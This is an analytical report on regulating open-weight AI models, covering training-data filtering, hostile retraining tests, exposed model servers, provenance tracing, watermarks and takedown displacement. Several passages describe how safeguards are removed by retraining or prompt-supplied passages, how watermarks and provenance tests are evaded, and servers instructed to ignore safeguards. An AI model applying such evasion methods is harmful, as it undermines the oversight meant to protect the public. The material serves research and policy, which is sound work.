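The best evidence for a durable limit comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, using the full collection for one model and versions without material related to biological threats for the others.

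The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the documents. A small AI classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, which was between 8% and 10% of the total.

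The researchers measured the effect with a quiz of harmless facts that people would need for dangerous work. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original quiz, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology. Subtler losses are possible, because the filter also removed many harmless documents.

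The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models' scores rose somewhat but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, even after 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had lasted less than a tenth as long.

The retraining was still small, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original run. That would hardly satisfy Harris, who wanted open releases to pause until removing safeguards cost nearly as much as training a new model. However, the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so we don't know how much more training it would have taken to undo the safeguards.

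The cost of the texts may be more of a barrier. The retraining dataset was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. Dangerous material is probably harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. But whoever assembles it can share it, as people already share altered models and malicious datasets on Hugging Face.

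The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, even though it was false.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented them from using the passages, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

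In 2025 they played down the problem, reasoning that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without an AI model. O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since changed his mind. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" (O'Brien, 2026). The original argument assumed that people would use AI as a chatbot that answers questions. O'Brien can write code without help but still gains a great deal from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the right papers might benefit similarly.

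Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information because they know what to look for. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had directly tested whether the same is true of large AI models. If it is, filtering will still hold back a model that can search the web. If a capable model can work out what it needs as it reads, filtering will achieve much less.

A reader of O'Brien's earlier summary of the research similarly objected that a clever enough model could reconstruct dangerous knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry. The developer could prevent this only by making the model worse at science in general.

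So far, filtering has not become less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities for the same reduction in the unwanted one. The filter worked better on larger models and held up against hostile retraining. The paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few supplied in the prompt. Its experiments can't show whether this would happen in a model the size of Kimi K3.

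### Why other filters have done less

Two companies have filtered the training data of much larger open-weight models, with weaker results.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 6.9 billion | About 120 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Subject | Biological threats | Biology, especially hazardous knowledge | Hacking |
| What the developer held back | Every flagged document, in the strictest version | Some hazardous text, and about half of several biology datasets | Cybersecurity data and training exercises |
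| Result | Close to chance on the harder quiz | No clear effect | 81% on an in-house test, against 90.5% without the measures |

OpenAI judged its filter by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect.

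That doesn't really contradict the other study. If a developer removes half of 1,000 documents on a subject, the model can still learn from the other 500. The comparison was also fairly loose, since gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained near-identical ones. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of a filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers seldom publish how much data they removed. A regulator who asked only whether a company filters its data couldn't tell thorough filtering from careless filtering.

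How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models better behaved, and in some experiments it made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A virus's properties are precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove most of those documents. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular document. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text.

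Hacking is a harder case, because much of what a model learns about how software works also applies to breaking it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material while trying to preserve general programming skill.

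Moonshot's measures doubled the model's failure rate on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than the previous Kimi model. The score for the version without the measures roughly indicates how much ability someone could recover by putting the missing material back. A company might reasonably make this change to avoid pushing open models further ahead at hacking, which was Moonshot's stated aim, but it only modestly reduces what an attacker can do.

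### OpenAI's test of a hostile gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss is the most fully described tampering test. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It removed the model's refusals and tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

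The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a leading closed model at the time, on four tests. It beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Retraining improved the model's hacking much less. It practised on 264 competition-style security puzzles, but its gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 completed any simulated network attack without hints. Most of the model's failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

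OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

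The conclusion about existing models was probably cautious, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the rival models in the comparison. The worst-case estimate may be too low, because OpenAI used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out. The hacking result in particular has become a poor guide to other models, given how much Z.AI improved GLM-5.2 through further training a year later. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

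Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, but only gpt-oss had a published test of hostile retraining, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. The image and video models they checked, which people often use for deepfakes, had neither. Developers may run tests without publishing them, and practice could have improved since the count, which predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

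Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, so an attacker had little reason to retrain it.

### Where a built-in limit is worth requiring

The case for a compulsory limit is strongest for biological weapons. The knowledge is specialised, few people need it from a public model, and an attacker would need scarce texts as well as computing power to restore it to a filtered model. Filtering also costs little compared with training. The same reasoning probably applies to chemical weapons, though O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology.

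A sensible rule would require developers to achieve a result rather than use a filter, since a filter can be as ineffective as the one for gpt-oss. A regulator could ask how much of the dangerous ability returns after independent testers spend $100,000 on retraining, and how much returns when the model is given relevant papers. The testers would need access to the weights. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute count careful selection of training data and audits with this kind of access among the most important techniques for open-weight models.

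Even a good result shouldn't be enough to approve a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. A filter mostly stops people who lack the money, data or patience to get around it, and with a pathogen the main worry is the few people who have all three. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests for each generation of models, because a filter that works on a small model may fail on one that learns quickly from what it reads.

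For hacking, requiring disclosure makes more sense than requiring removal. Developers could publish scores with and without their filters, as Moonshot did, and also after retraining. Compulsory removal might deprive defenders of a useful tool for a fairly small reduction in risk.

Developers should keep child abuse images out of their training data whatever the effect on the finished model, because the images are illegal and record real abuse. It is much less certain that this would stop an image model from producing such material, because the filtering experiments used language models. Civitai's users adapted existing image models to make tens of thousands of models of real people, so teaching an image model a new subject is evidently not very hard.

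Filtering is least effective against fraud, because no filter could remove a model's ability to write fake payment reminders without also removing its ability to write real ones.

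## How much can a regulator see?

Nobody can filter the ability to commit fraud out of a model, so a regulator that wants to reduce fraud has to find out where it is happening. There is no central log of how open-weight models are used, and different organisations hold only partial records, which they keep for their own purposes.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
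| Public model listings | Hosts; anyone can collect them | Which models exist and how their makers describe them | Private copies and mislabelled models |
| Download counts | Hosts, which publish rough totals | Which models people fetch | What they do next |
| Hosted-use records | Companies that run open models for customers | How much people use each model, and sometimes what they ask | Anyone who runs the model themselves |
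| Internet scans | Security researchers | Model servers that strangers can reach | Servers closed to outsiders |
| Abuse on closed services | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | What malicious users attempt | People who have moved to an open model |
| Incident reports | Police, charities and helplines | Harm that somebody noticed | Unnoticed harm, and usually which model caused it |
| Seized devices | Police | The model, the requests and the results | Everyone the police have no reason to search |

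If someone runs a model on their own laptop and shows nobody the results, a regulator can see at most one anonymous download unless the police seize the laptop.

### Listings and downloads

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public listings of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the parent model they started from, which let the researchers draw family trees. One IBM model, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. But naming a parent is optional, and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of the site's models have no parent listed.

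Only 67% of the models had a model card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to child, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. A developer's conditions on use can therefore disappear from the listing after one or two generations.

Download counts depend heavily on who does the counting. *The ATOM Report* uses Hugging Face's public figures, which include every request for a model's files, even those made by programs. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, had the company's internal logs and could count each user once a day. They also found that old software keeps fetching old models. One popular program for running models downloads a small model from Meta whenever its developers test their code. To exclude this traffic, they ignored downloads of models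 more than a year old in some rankings.

The ranking of developers by downloads may depend on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek about twice Alibaba's share of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. In *The ATOM Report*, Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads by March 2026 and DeepSeek was far behind. The periods differ, but automated requests for small Qwen models probably explain some of the discrepancy. A regulator that could demand a host's internal logs would get much better figures than the public ones.

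Popularity is also a poor sign of misuse. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and websites probably use it for moderation. Download counts are a fairly good guide to which models deserve testing, however. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*, so a regulator who examines only frontier releases would miss most of what people download.

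### Hosted use and exposed servers

Companies that run open models for customers can measure use directly. *The ATOM Report* uses records from the marketplace OpenRouter, but these cover only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's records because its customers and models are unrepresentative.

By January 2026, Meta's share in these records had fallen to zero. But in a survey published that month of servers that people run themselves, Meta's Llama was the most common model family. A regulator with only these records might have concluded that people had stopped using Llama.

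Over 293 days, that survey, *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that were running the Ollama program and that strangers could reach. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran it with Censys, which scans the internet. A little over 30% of the computers were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

The headline number may overstate how many machines there are. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and some of these may be the same home computer counted again under a new internet address. A steadier core of about 23,000 machines generated most of the activity, and 13% of the machines produced nearly 76% of the sightings.

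At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because many machines don't reveal their instructions. The figure also doesn't show how many people run models with their safeguards removed, since those models don't need such instructions.

Most importantly, the survey covers only people who changed a setting, on purpose or by mistake, because Ollama otherwise accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. These people may be quite unlike other Ollama users. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines they found. The owner of an exposed server may be a victim, since a spammer can use it without permission and leave the owner to pay for the electricity.

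### Abuse elsewhere, incidents and seized devices

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open models study abuse on comparable closed services. If criminals are asking a closed model to write a new kind of scam, others are probably asking open models for the same thing. Studying closed services can help developers learn about methods of abuse, but it is a misleading way to measure how much abuse there is. When a closed service improves its filters, some of the people it blocks will give up and others will download an open model, and the company's abuse figures fall in both cases.

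Incident reports record the harm itself, which is what a regulator cares about. But a woman who finds a fake nude of herself can seldom know which model made it, and a pensioner who receives a fluent scam email may not suspect AI at all. Reports of AI-generated child abuse material are rising, which shows that the problem is growing but not how much of the material comes from open-weight models.

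A seized computer is the only signal in the table that can give a full picture of private use, because police may find the model, the user's requests and the output together. But police mostly find offenders who have contacted someone else, so the people they examine are unlikely to be typical.

### Recognising a model after someone has changed it

If investigators find a harmful model on one computer, they will want to know where else it is. The simplest tool for finding copies is a hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a host can automatically block exact copies of a banned model.

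Ordinary compression defeats hash matching. When a redistributor reduces a model from 16 bits per weight to 4, nearly every number in the file changes, so its hash no longer matches the original's. The compressed model still behaves much like the original because each weight keeps roughly the same value.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares model weights directly. It samples the same positions in each model, which takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 MB of data for a 15 GB model. On a similarity scale where identical models score 1, a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

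Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate a probability for such a match. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. Someone could shuffle them, rearrange the connections to fit, and get exactly the same answers. Two models trained from different random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. But if one developer retrains a copy of another's model, the copy's 57th unit, for example, will usually still resemble the 57th unit of the original.

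An auditor measures how well two models match, then shuffles the units of one of them many times and measures again each time. For unrelated models, the real order should do no better than a random one. The chance of getting so good a match between unrelated models is

(1 + shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + all shuffles).

If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the real order, the p-value is 1/1,000. A faster version of the test needs no repeated shuffling. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models, including pairs in which one model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

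Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units before publishing it, which defeats the exact test. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that still works because it lines the units up first, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

Investigators can also compare models without access to their weights, for instance when a company sells access to a model and claims to have built it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models random snippets of text and checks whether they predict the same next word more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers did not try the test against people working to evade it.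 *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 altered models in its test to the correct family out of six.

Researchers agree less about how well such methods work in general. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches can fail to tell models apart in many situations. Tests based on weights cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers inherits none of that model's weights.

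A more basic limit is that a model's ancestry is not evidence of wrongdoing. A hospital's version of Qwen and a version stripped of its safeguards both descend from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir say that at 4 bits or fewer their tool can't reliably distinguish a compressed copy from a lightly retrained model, and 72% of the formats SentinelLABS observed were 4-bit. An investigator could use tracing to group models into families but would still have to send a model test requests to see whether it refuses them.

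### Watermarks

Tracing identifies a model that investigators already have, but a watermark in the output could help when they have only a scam email. The developer makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers won't notice but a detector can look for. Closed services can add the watermark with a separate program as the model writes. Users of open weights could switch that program off, so the developer has to build the watermark into the model itself.

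*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a model's text by altering the model's final layer. Its detector found at least 99% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. The developer must keep the original layer secret, so the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

Watermarks weaken when people alter the model. *MarkTune* (2025), which describes a different watermarking method, reports that detection fell from 96% to 75% after mild compression and to 58% after blending with another model. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining alone could do more damage, cutting detection of a standard watermark from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the retraining and 28–40% on other subjects. The paper's training method makes a watermark survive blending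 much better, by an average of 25 percentage points for one common way of blending.

These are ordinary changes that people make for innocent reasons. A criminal can also have another model rephrase the text, or choose a model with no watermark. Many models have none. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarking or tracing in the documentation of any popular developer they checked. A watermark will therefore catch some careless users, but its absence is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

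### Screening two million models

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a host has 2,000,000 models, of which 12,360 break its rules. (10a Labs classified that many repositories as stripped models, copies, blends or malicious datasets, although few hosts ban all of these.) Suppose an automatic screen catches 95% of the violating models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These error rates are assumptions, not measurements of any real system.

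| | Break the rules | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,742 | 19,876 | 31,618 |
| Not flagged | 618 | 1,967,764 | 1,968,382 |

The screen flagged 31,618 models, of which 11,742 (37%) break the rules, so a host that deleted every flagged model would remove more harmless models than harmful ones.

People therefore have to check the results. At 15 minutes per model, this would take

31,618 × 0.25 hours ≈ 7,900 hours,

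or about five people working for a year. If reviewers had to run each model and test it for two hours, the host would need about 40 people. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, the host would still delete almost 1,000 harmless models, so it would need an appeals process as well.

The backlog of existing models is the largest burden. Hugging Face grew from 1.88 million models in August 2025 to 2.9 million in July 2026, or roughly 3,000 a day. At the same rates, the screen would flag about 47 new models a day, which would take 12 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A company of Hugging Face's size surely has the staff for that.

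Better targeting would reduce the work further. About 70% of the candidates that 10a Labs found through keywords were relevant, compared with 37% here, but this approach works only until makers change their labels.

The example also shows why small accuracy tests are not enough. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Across two million models, that rate could produce more than 50,000 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their benchmark is small, and their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

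### A shared database and a public monitor

Laws in California and the EU already require some developers to report serious incidents, but developers of open-weight models rarely learn of them. Tse and colleagues recommend sharing early warnings across the ecosystem. A database for these warnings could take reports from police, banks, hosts, victims' charities and closed AI services. Each report would need to record the harm, the date, the model if known, and how it was identified, because a file recovered from a suspect's computer is much better evidence than a victim's guess.

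Pooling the reports would remove duplicates, and the duplicates are themselves informative. Imagine that police record 200 deepfake cases in a year, a helpline records 300, and 30 cases appear in both. If the two sources are independent, the helpline has heard about 15% of the police's cases, so it has probably heard about 15% of all cases. The estimated total is

200 × 300 ÷ 30 = 2,000,

although the two lists contain only 470 different cases. In practice, someone who calls a helpline is probably more likely than others to go to the police, which would make the true total higher. Cases that no victim ever discovers remain outside the estimate.

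The main difficulty is getting people to report. Companies may fear lawsuits and victims may fear exposure, so the database would need confidential reporting and strict limits on who can read individual cases. Its operators could publish totals and warnings without names.

A public monitoring body could also look for problems before anyone reports them. It could obtain internal download logs from hosts, repeat the scans for exposed servers, and trace newly popular models to their parent models. Casper and colleagues warn that mapping a whole host with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Comparing each model only with a list of well-known parents is more manageable. At two minutes per model, 100 computers could check 2.9 million models in about 40 days, though Bin Adil and Aamir's tool handles only language models in certain file formats.

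Such a body would be best at spotting changes, such as the unusually fast spread of a new hacking model with its safeguards removed. Security teams and hosts could act on that information within days. The body would be of little help to a detective looking for one person, and a foreign host could refuse to hand over its logs.

### The privacy cost of seeing more

To observe private use directly, a government would have to collect information from people who have done nothing wrong. If hosts had to record who downloads certain models, for example, most people on the list would probably be hobbyists, researchers and novelists. The list would also attract hackers and governments with other motives.

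Requiring programs such as Ollama to report what users type would be far more intrusive. It would also miss the people regulators most need to catch, because Ollama's code is public and anyone with modest programming skills could remove the reporting.

A regulator can keep most of the benefit of oversight while intruding less on privacy if it routinely collects totals but needs a warrant for information about a particular person, including a cloud company's customer.

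Surveys can also measure private behaviour without exposing anyone. In one established method, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they have, say, used AI to make a sexual image of someone they know. Those who get heads answer truthfully and those who get tails say yes regardless, so a yes incriminates nobody. If 52% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 2 from the half who answered truthfully, giving an estimated rate of 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. With 10,000 respondents the margin of error would be about two percentage points, and some people would still lie. That is too rough to track small changes from year to year, but it would show whether a few thousand people or millions were doing it.

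## Does closing a source reduce misuse or move it?

Displacement occurs when activity that enforcement removed from one place reappears elsewhere. If nearly all of it reappears, deleting models prevents little harm, but if most of it doesn't, hosts can prevent a good deal of harm without anyone inspecting private computers. The best-documented test so far is Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people, although researchers measured the supply of models much better than the harm.

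### Civitai before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai. They also sorted by hand 15,349 models from two popular image-model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that about 2,080 depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women.

Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 were of people in film and television, 25 of musicians, 14 of adult film performers and 13 of internet personalities. They made up 0.3% of the total but had nearly 10% of the downloads.

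Most of the files are adapters, small add-ons that let a general image model depict a particular person and don't work without that model. Making one takes a small set of photographs, a good home computer and a little time, so people can replace a deleted adapter fairly easily. In December 2024, people uploaded almost 2,400 models of celebrities.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted a similar total of 33,804 adapters that the site had flagged as depicting a real person. They asked three language models whom each adapter depicted and kept the answers on which at least two agreed, which left 8,243 different people. The method could recognise only people with some public record, so it would miss private people, such as a classmate.

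Civitai had already tried a narrower rule in August 2024, when it banned "bounties" (users' paid requests for a model or an image) for depictions of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and identified 323 that asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman. Such requests continued after the rule, but it may still have reduced them, since the study doesn't compare their rate before and after. The data end too early to show the effect of the wider ban.

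Enforcement was patchy even where Civitai had apparently recognised what a bounty was for. The site put a notice on some bounties saying that only non-sexual images of the person were allowed. This notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but only 58% of the explicit ones.

### The ban and the copies

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that, before the ban, Civitai had already responded to pressure from payment firms by stopping people from earning money with content depicting real people and making that content harder to find. When the ban came, 404 Media predicted that it would significantly hamper people making sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

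The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* predicted that the ban would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, but Civitai deleted at least 50,000. The difference is not surprising, since five more months of uploads at the December rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

Some users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. By July it was also restricting celebrity and pornographic models, though it called the restrictions temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that payment firms were again the reason. Other users copied models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models that month.

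The 5,000 models are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. That count is a minimum, because the reporter checked only one host while people were still uploading, and nobody can count the copies on private computers. Hugging Face then took down some of the models that Transformer reported to it, but neither outlet counted how many of the 5,000 were left.

In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often go with sexual deepfakes and found over 29,000 models, especially on Civitai. Comparing this count with the 50,000 deletions doesn't show how much the ban cut supply or how much of the supply came back, because the search only matched words in models' names. Many of the results may depict nobody real, and the search would miss any model of a real person uploaded under a neutral name.

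### What researchers measured

A takedown can succeed by one measure and fail by another. At least six outcomes matter, and for most of them there are no figures from after the ban.

| Outcome | What is known about the Civitai ban |
|---|---|
| Files removed | At least 50,000 |
| Files still obtainable | More than 5,000 on one host in July 2025; private copies unknown |
| Downloads | 14.9 million before the ban; no comparable figure afterwards |
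| Active users | Hundreds of people in the group that saved the models; otherwise unknown |
| Images made | Not measured before or after |
| Victims harmed | Not measured; at least 8,243 people had models of them before the ban |

The ban clearly reduced the number of files on the largest site, but it is unknown whether fewer women were harmed. Someone who saved one adapter in 2024 can still make thousands of images with it, while people may have tried many of the deleted files once and forgotten them. Hawkins and colleagues doubted that anyone could count the images, because people run the models on their own machines.

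### The arithmetic of displacement

A simple rule gives a first estimate:

net reduction = share removed × share that does not return.

Suppose the 50,000 deleted files were nearly all the public models of this kind, and a tenth of them came back. The number of public models would then fall by about 90%. Downloads might fall by less, because people who save files in a hurry probably start with the popular ones. If the returning tenth had accounted for half of all downloads, downloads could fall by as little as 50%.

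The same rule applies to language models. In the 10a Labs study, three redistributors made 52% of the repackaged copies of models without safeguards. Suppose Hugging Face removed all three.

| Share of removed copies that returns (assumed) | Net reduction in copies |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Half | 26% |
| Nine-tenths | about 5% |

The return rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The middle row may be optimistic, because the largest redistributor has automated much of the work and could presumably repeat it from a new account.

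10a Labs notes that the profile and models of one of the three redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. Those models made up 936 of the 8,164 copies, or 11%. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the host or the owner removed them, and it didn't check whether the copies reappeared. The removal therefore cut the number of copies by at most 11%. It probably cut the number of different models available by less, because other redistributors may have copied the same ones. The other two redistributors had 45% of the copies that were left.

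The rule leaves out newcomers, who may fill the gap even if nothing that was removed returns. It also leaves out how long a reduction lasts, though a reduction of a month is worth much less than one of several years. Police campaigns against other online services give some idea of how much these omissions matter.

### Attack-for-hire websites

Some websites charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Their customers are mostly unskilled, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of a game. In December 2022, police in several countries seized 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. They seized 11 in May 2023, nine of them for the second time.

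*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually good data. The police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page run by the researchers, who could then count people trying to reach a closed service. The researchers also had four separate sets of attack records, and compared the number of attacks after each wave of seizures with the number expected from earlier trends and seasonal patterns.

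After the first wave, 25 of the 48 services returned, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The police may not have caused all of the drop, because attacks often decline around Christmas. After the second wave, every seized service came back, and the number of attacks barely changed.

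By the simple rule, the first wave should have removed about a quarter of the services for good:

50% seized × 48% that never returned = 24%.

Attacks recovered anyway, which Vu and colleagues attribute largely to small new services. A 20% to 40% cut lasting six weeks prevents only about 2% to 5% of a year's attacks.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found a similar result after an earlier raid, in which the FBI seized 15 such sites in December 2018. One was popular again within three days under a new address, which had been registered six months before the raid and kept in reserve.

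The campaign may have changed attitudes more than the number of attacks. On a large hacking forum, users discussed the risk of arrest more and claimed less often that the services were legal. A few operators tried to sell their code or looked for ordinary programming work.

### Darknet markets

Darknet markets are hidden websites where people buy drugs, stolen card details and other illegal goods, mostly with Bitcoin. Bitcoin payments are public, so researchers can follow the money after a market closes. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) uses 133 million transactions to study 24 closures between 2011 and 2019. Police raids closed some of the markets, and administrators closed others, often stealing their customers' money.

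Total trade across all markets dropped after each closure but then recovered. Recovery took nine days on average, and three days or less in half the cases. Two-thirds of the users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one that was already the biggest. Five days after a closure, 85% of the regular users who would normally have been active were trading elsewhere.

The people who dropped out were mostly small customers. The typical user who moved had traded about $3,900 in total, ten times as much as the typical user who dropped out. A closure can therefore stop many people from trading without reducing total trade by much.

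Regular traders can also trade without a market. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, found that half of the users of 40 markets also traded directly with one another. Lasting pairs of traders tended to keep trading with each other after the market where they met closed.

### The largest deepfake pornography site

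MrDeepFakes was a site where people shared sexual deepfakes and advice on making them. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), much of its early growth came from members of Reddit's deepfake forum who moved there when Reddit banned the forum in 2018. The site closed on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

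Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites over the following 23 weeks. For each site, they combined its sections for other kinds of pornography into a mixture that matched deepfake activity before May, and used it to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the law.

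Activity rose well above the estimate on all three sites. One forum had about 737 more posts a week than estimated and 111 more newly active contributors. A request board on 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86% began with a request for a fake sexual image, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The third site had about 103 more posts a week labelled as AI-generated, but two related categories showed no significant change.

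Displacement can't explain all of this. Over 23 weeks, 111 extra contributors a week comes to about 2,550, but only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. The 2,550 may include some people more than once, since the study counts a contributor as new again after two months' absence. Better AI tools were probably also drawing people in, and a comparison with ordinary pornography would not detect that. On the forum with the 737 extra posts, the rise began in March, before either event.

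The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. It is good evidence that the two together did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, and weaker evidence that they caused the increase. The Act's rules for platforms had not yet taken effect, so the results don't show what active enforcement would do.

### How model files differ

A seized attack service stops working for all its customers at once, so they must find another, whereas deleting a model has no effect on people who already have it. In this respect, the police studies probably overstate what a host can achieve. Re-uploading a file is also much easier than rebuilding a business, and the copy works as well as the original.

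In other ways, model files may be easier to suppress than attack services or drug markets. The owner of an attack service or a drug market loses income every day it is offline, but most people who share models earn almost nothing from it, so some will not bother to come back. Drug buyers also need a regular supply, while a casual user who can't find a model of a particular actress may lose interest.

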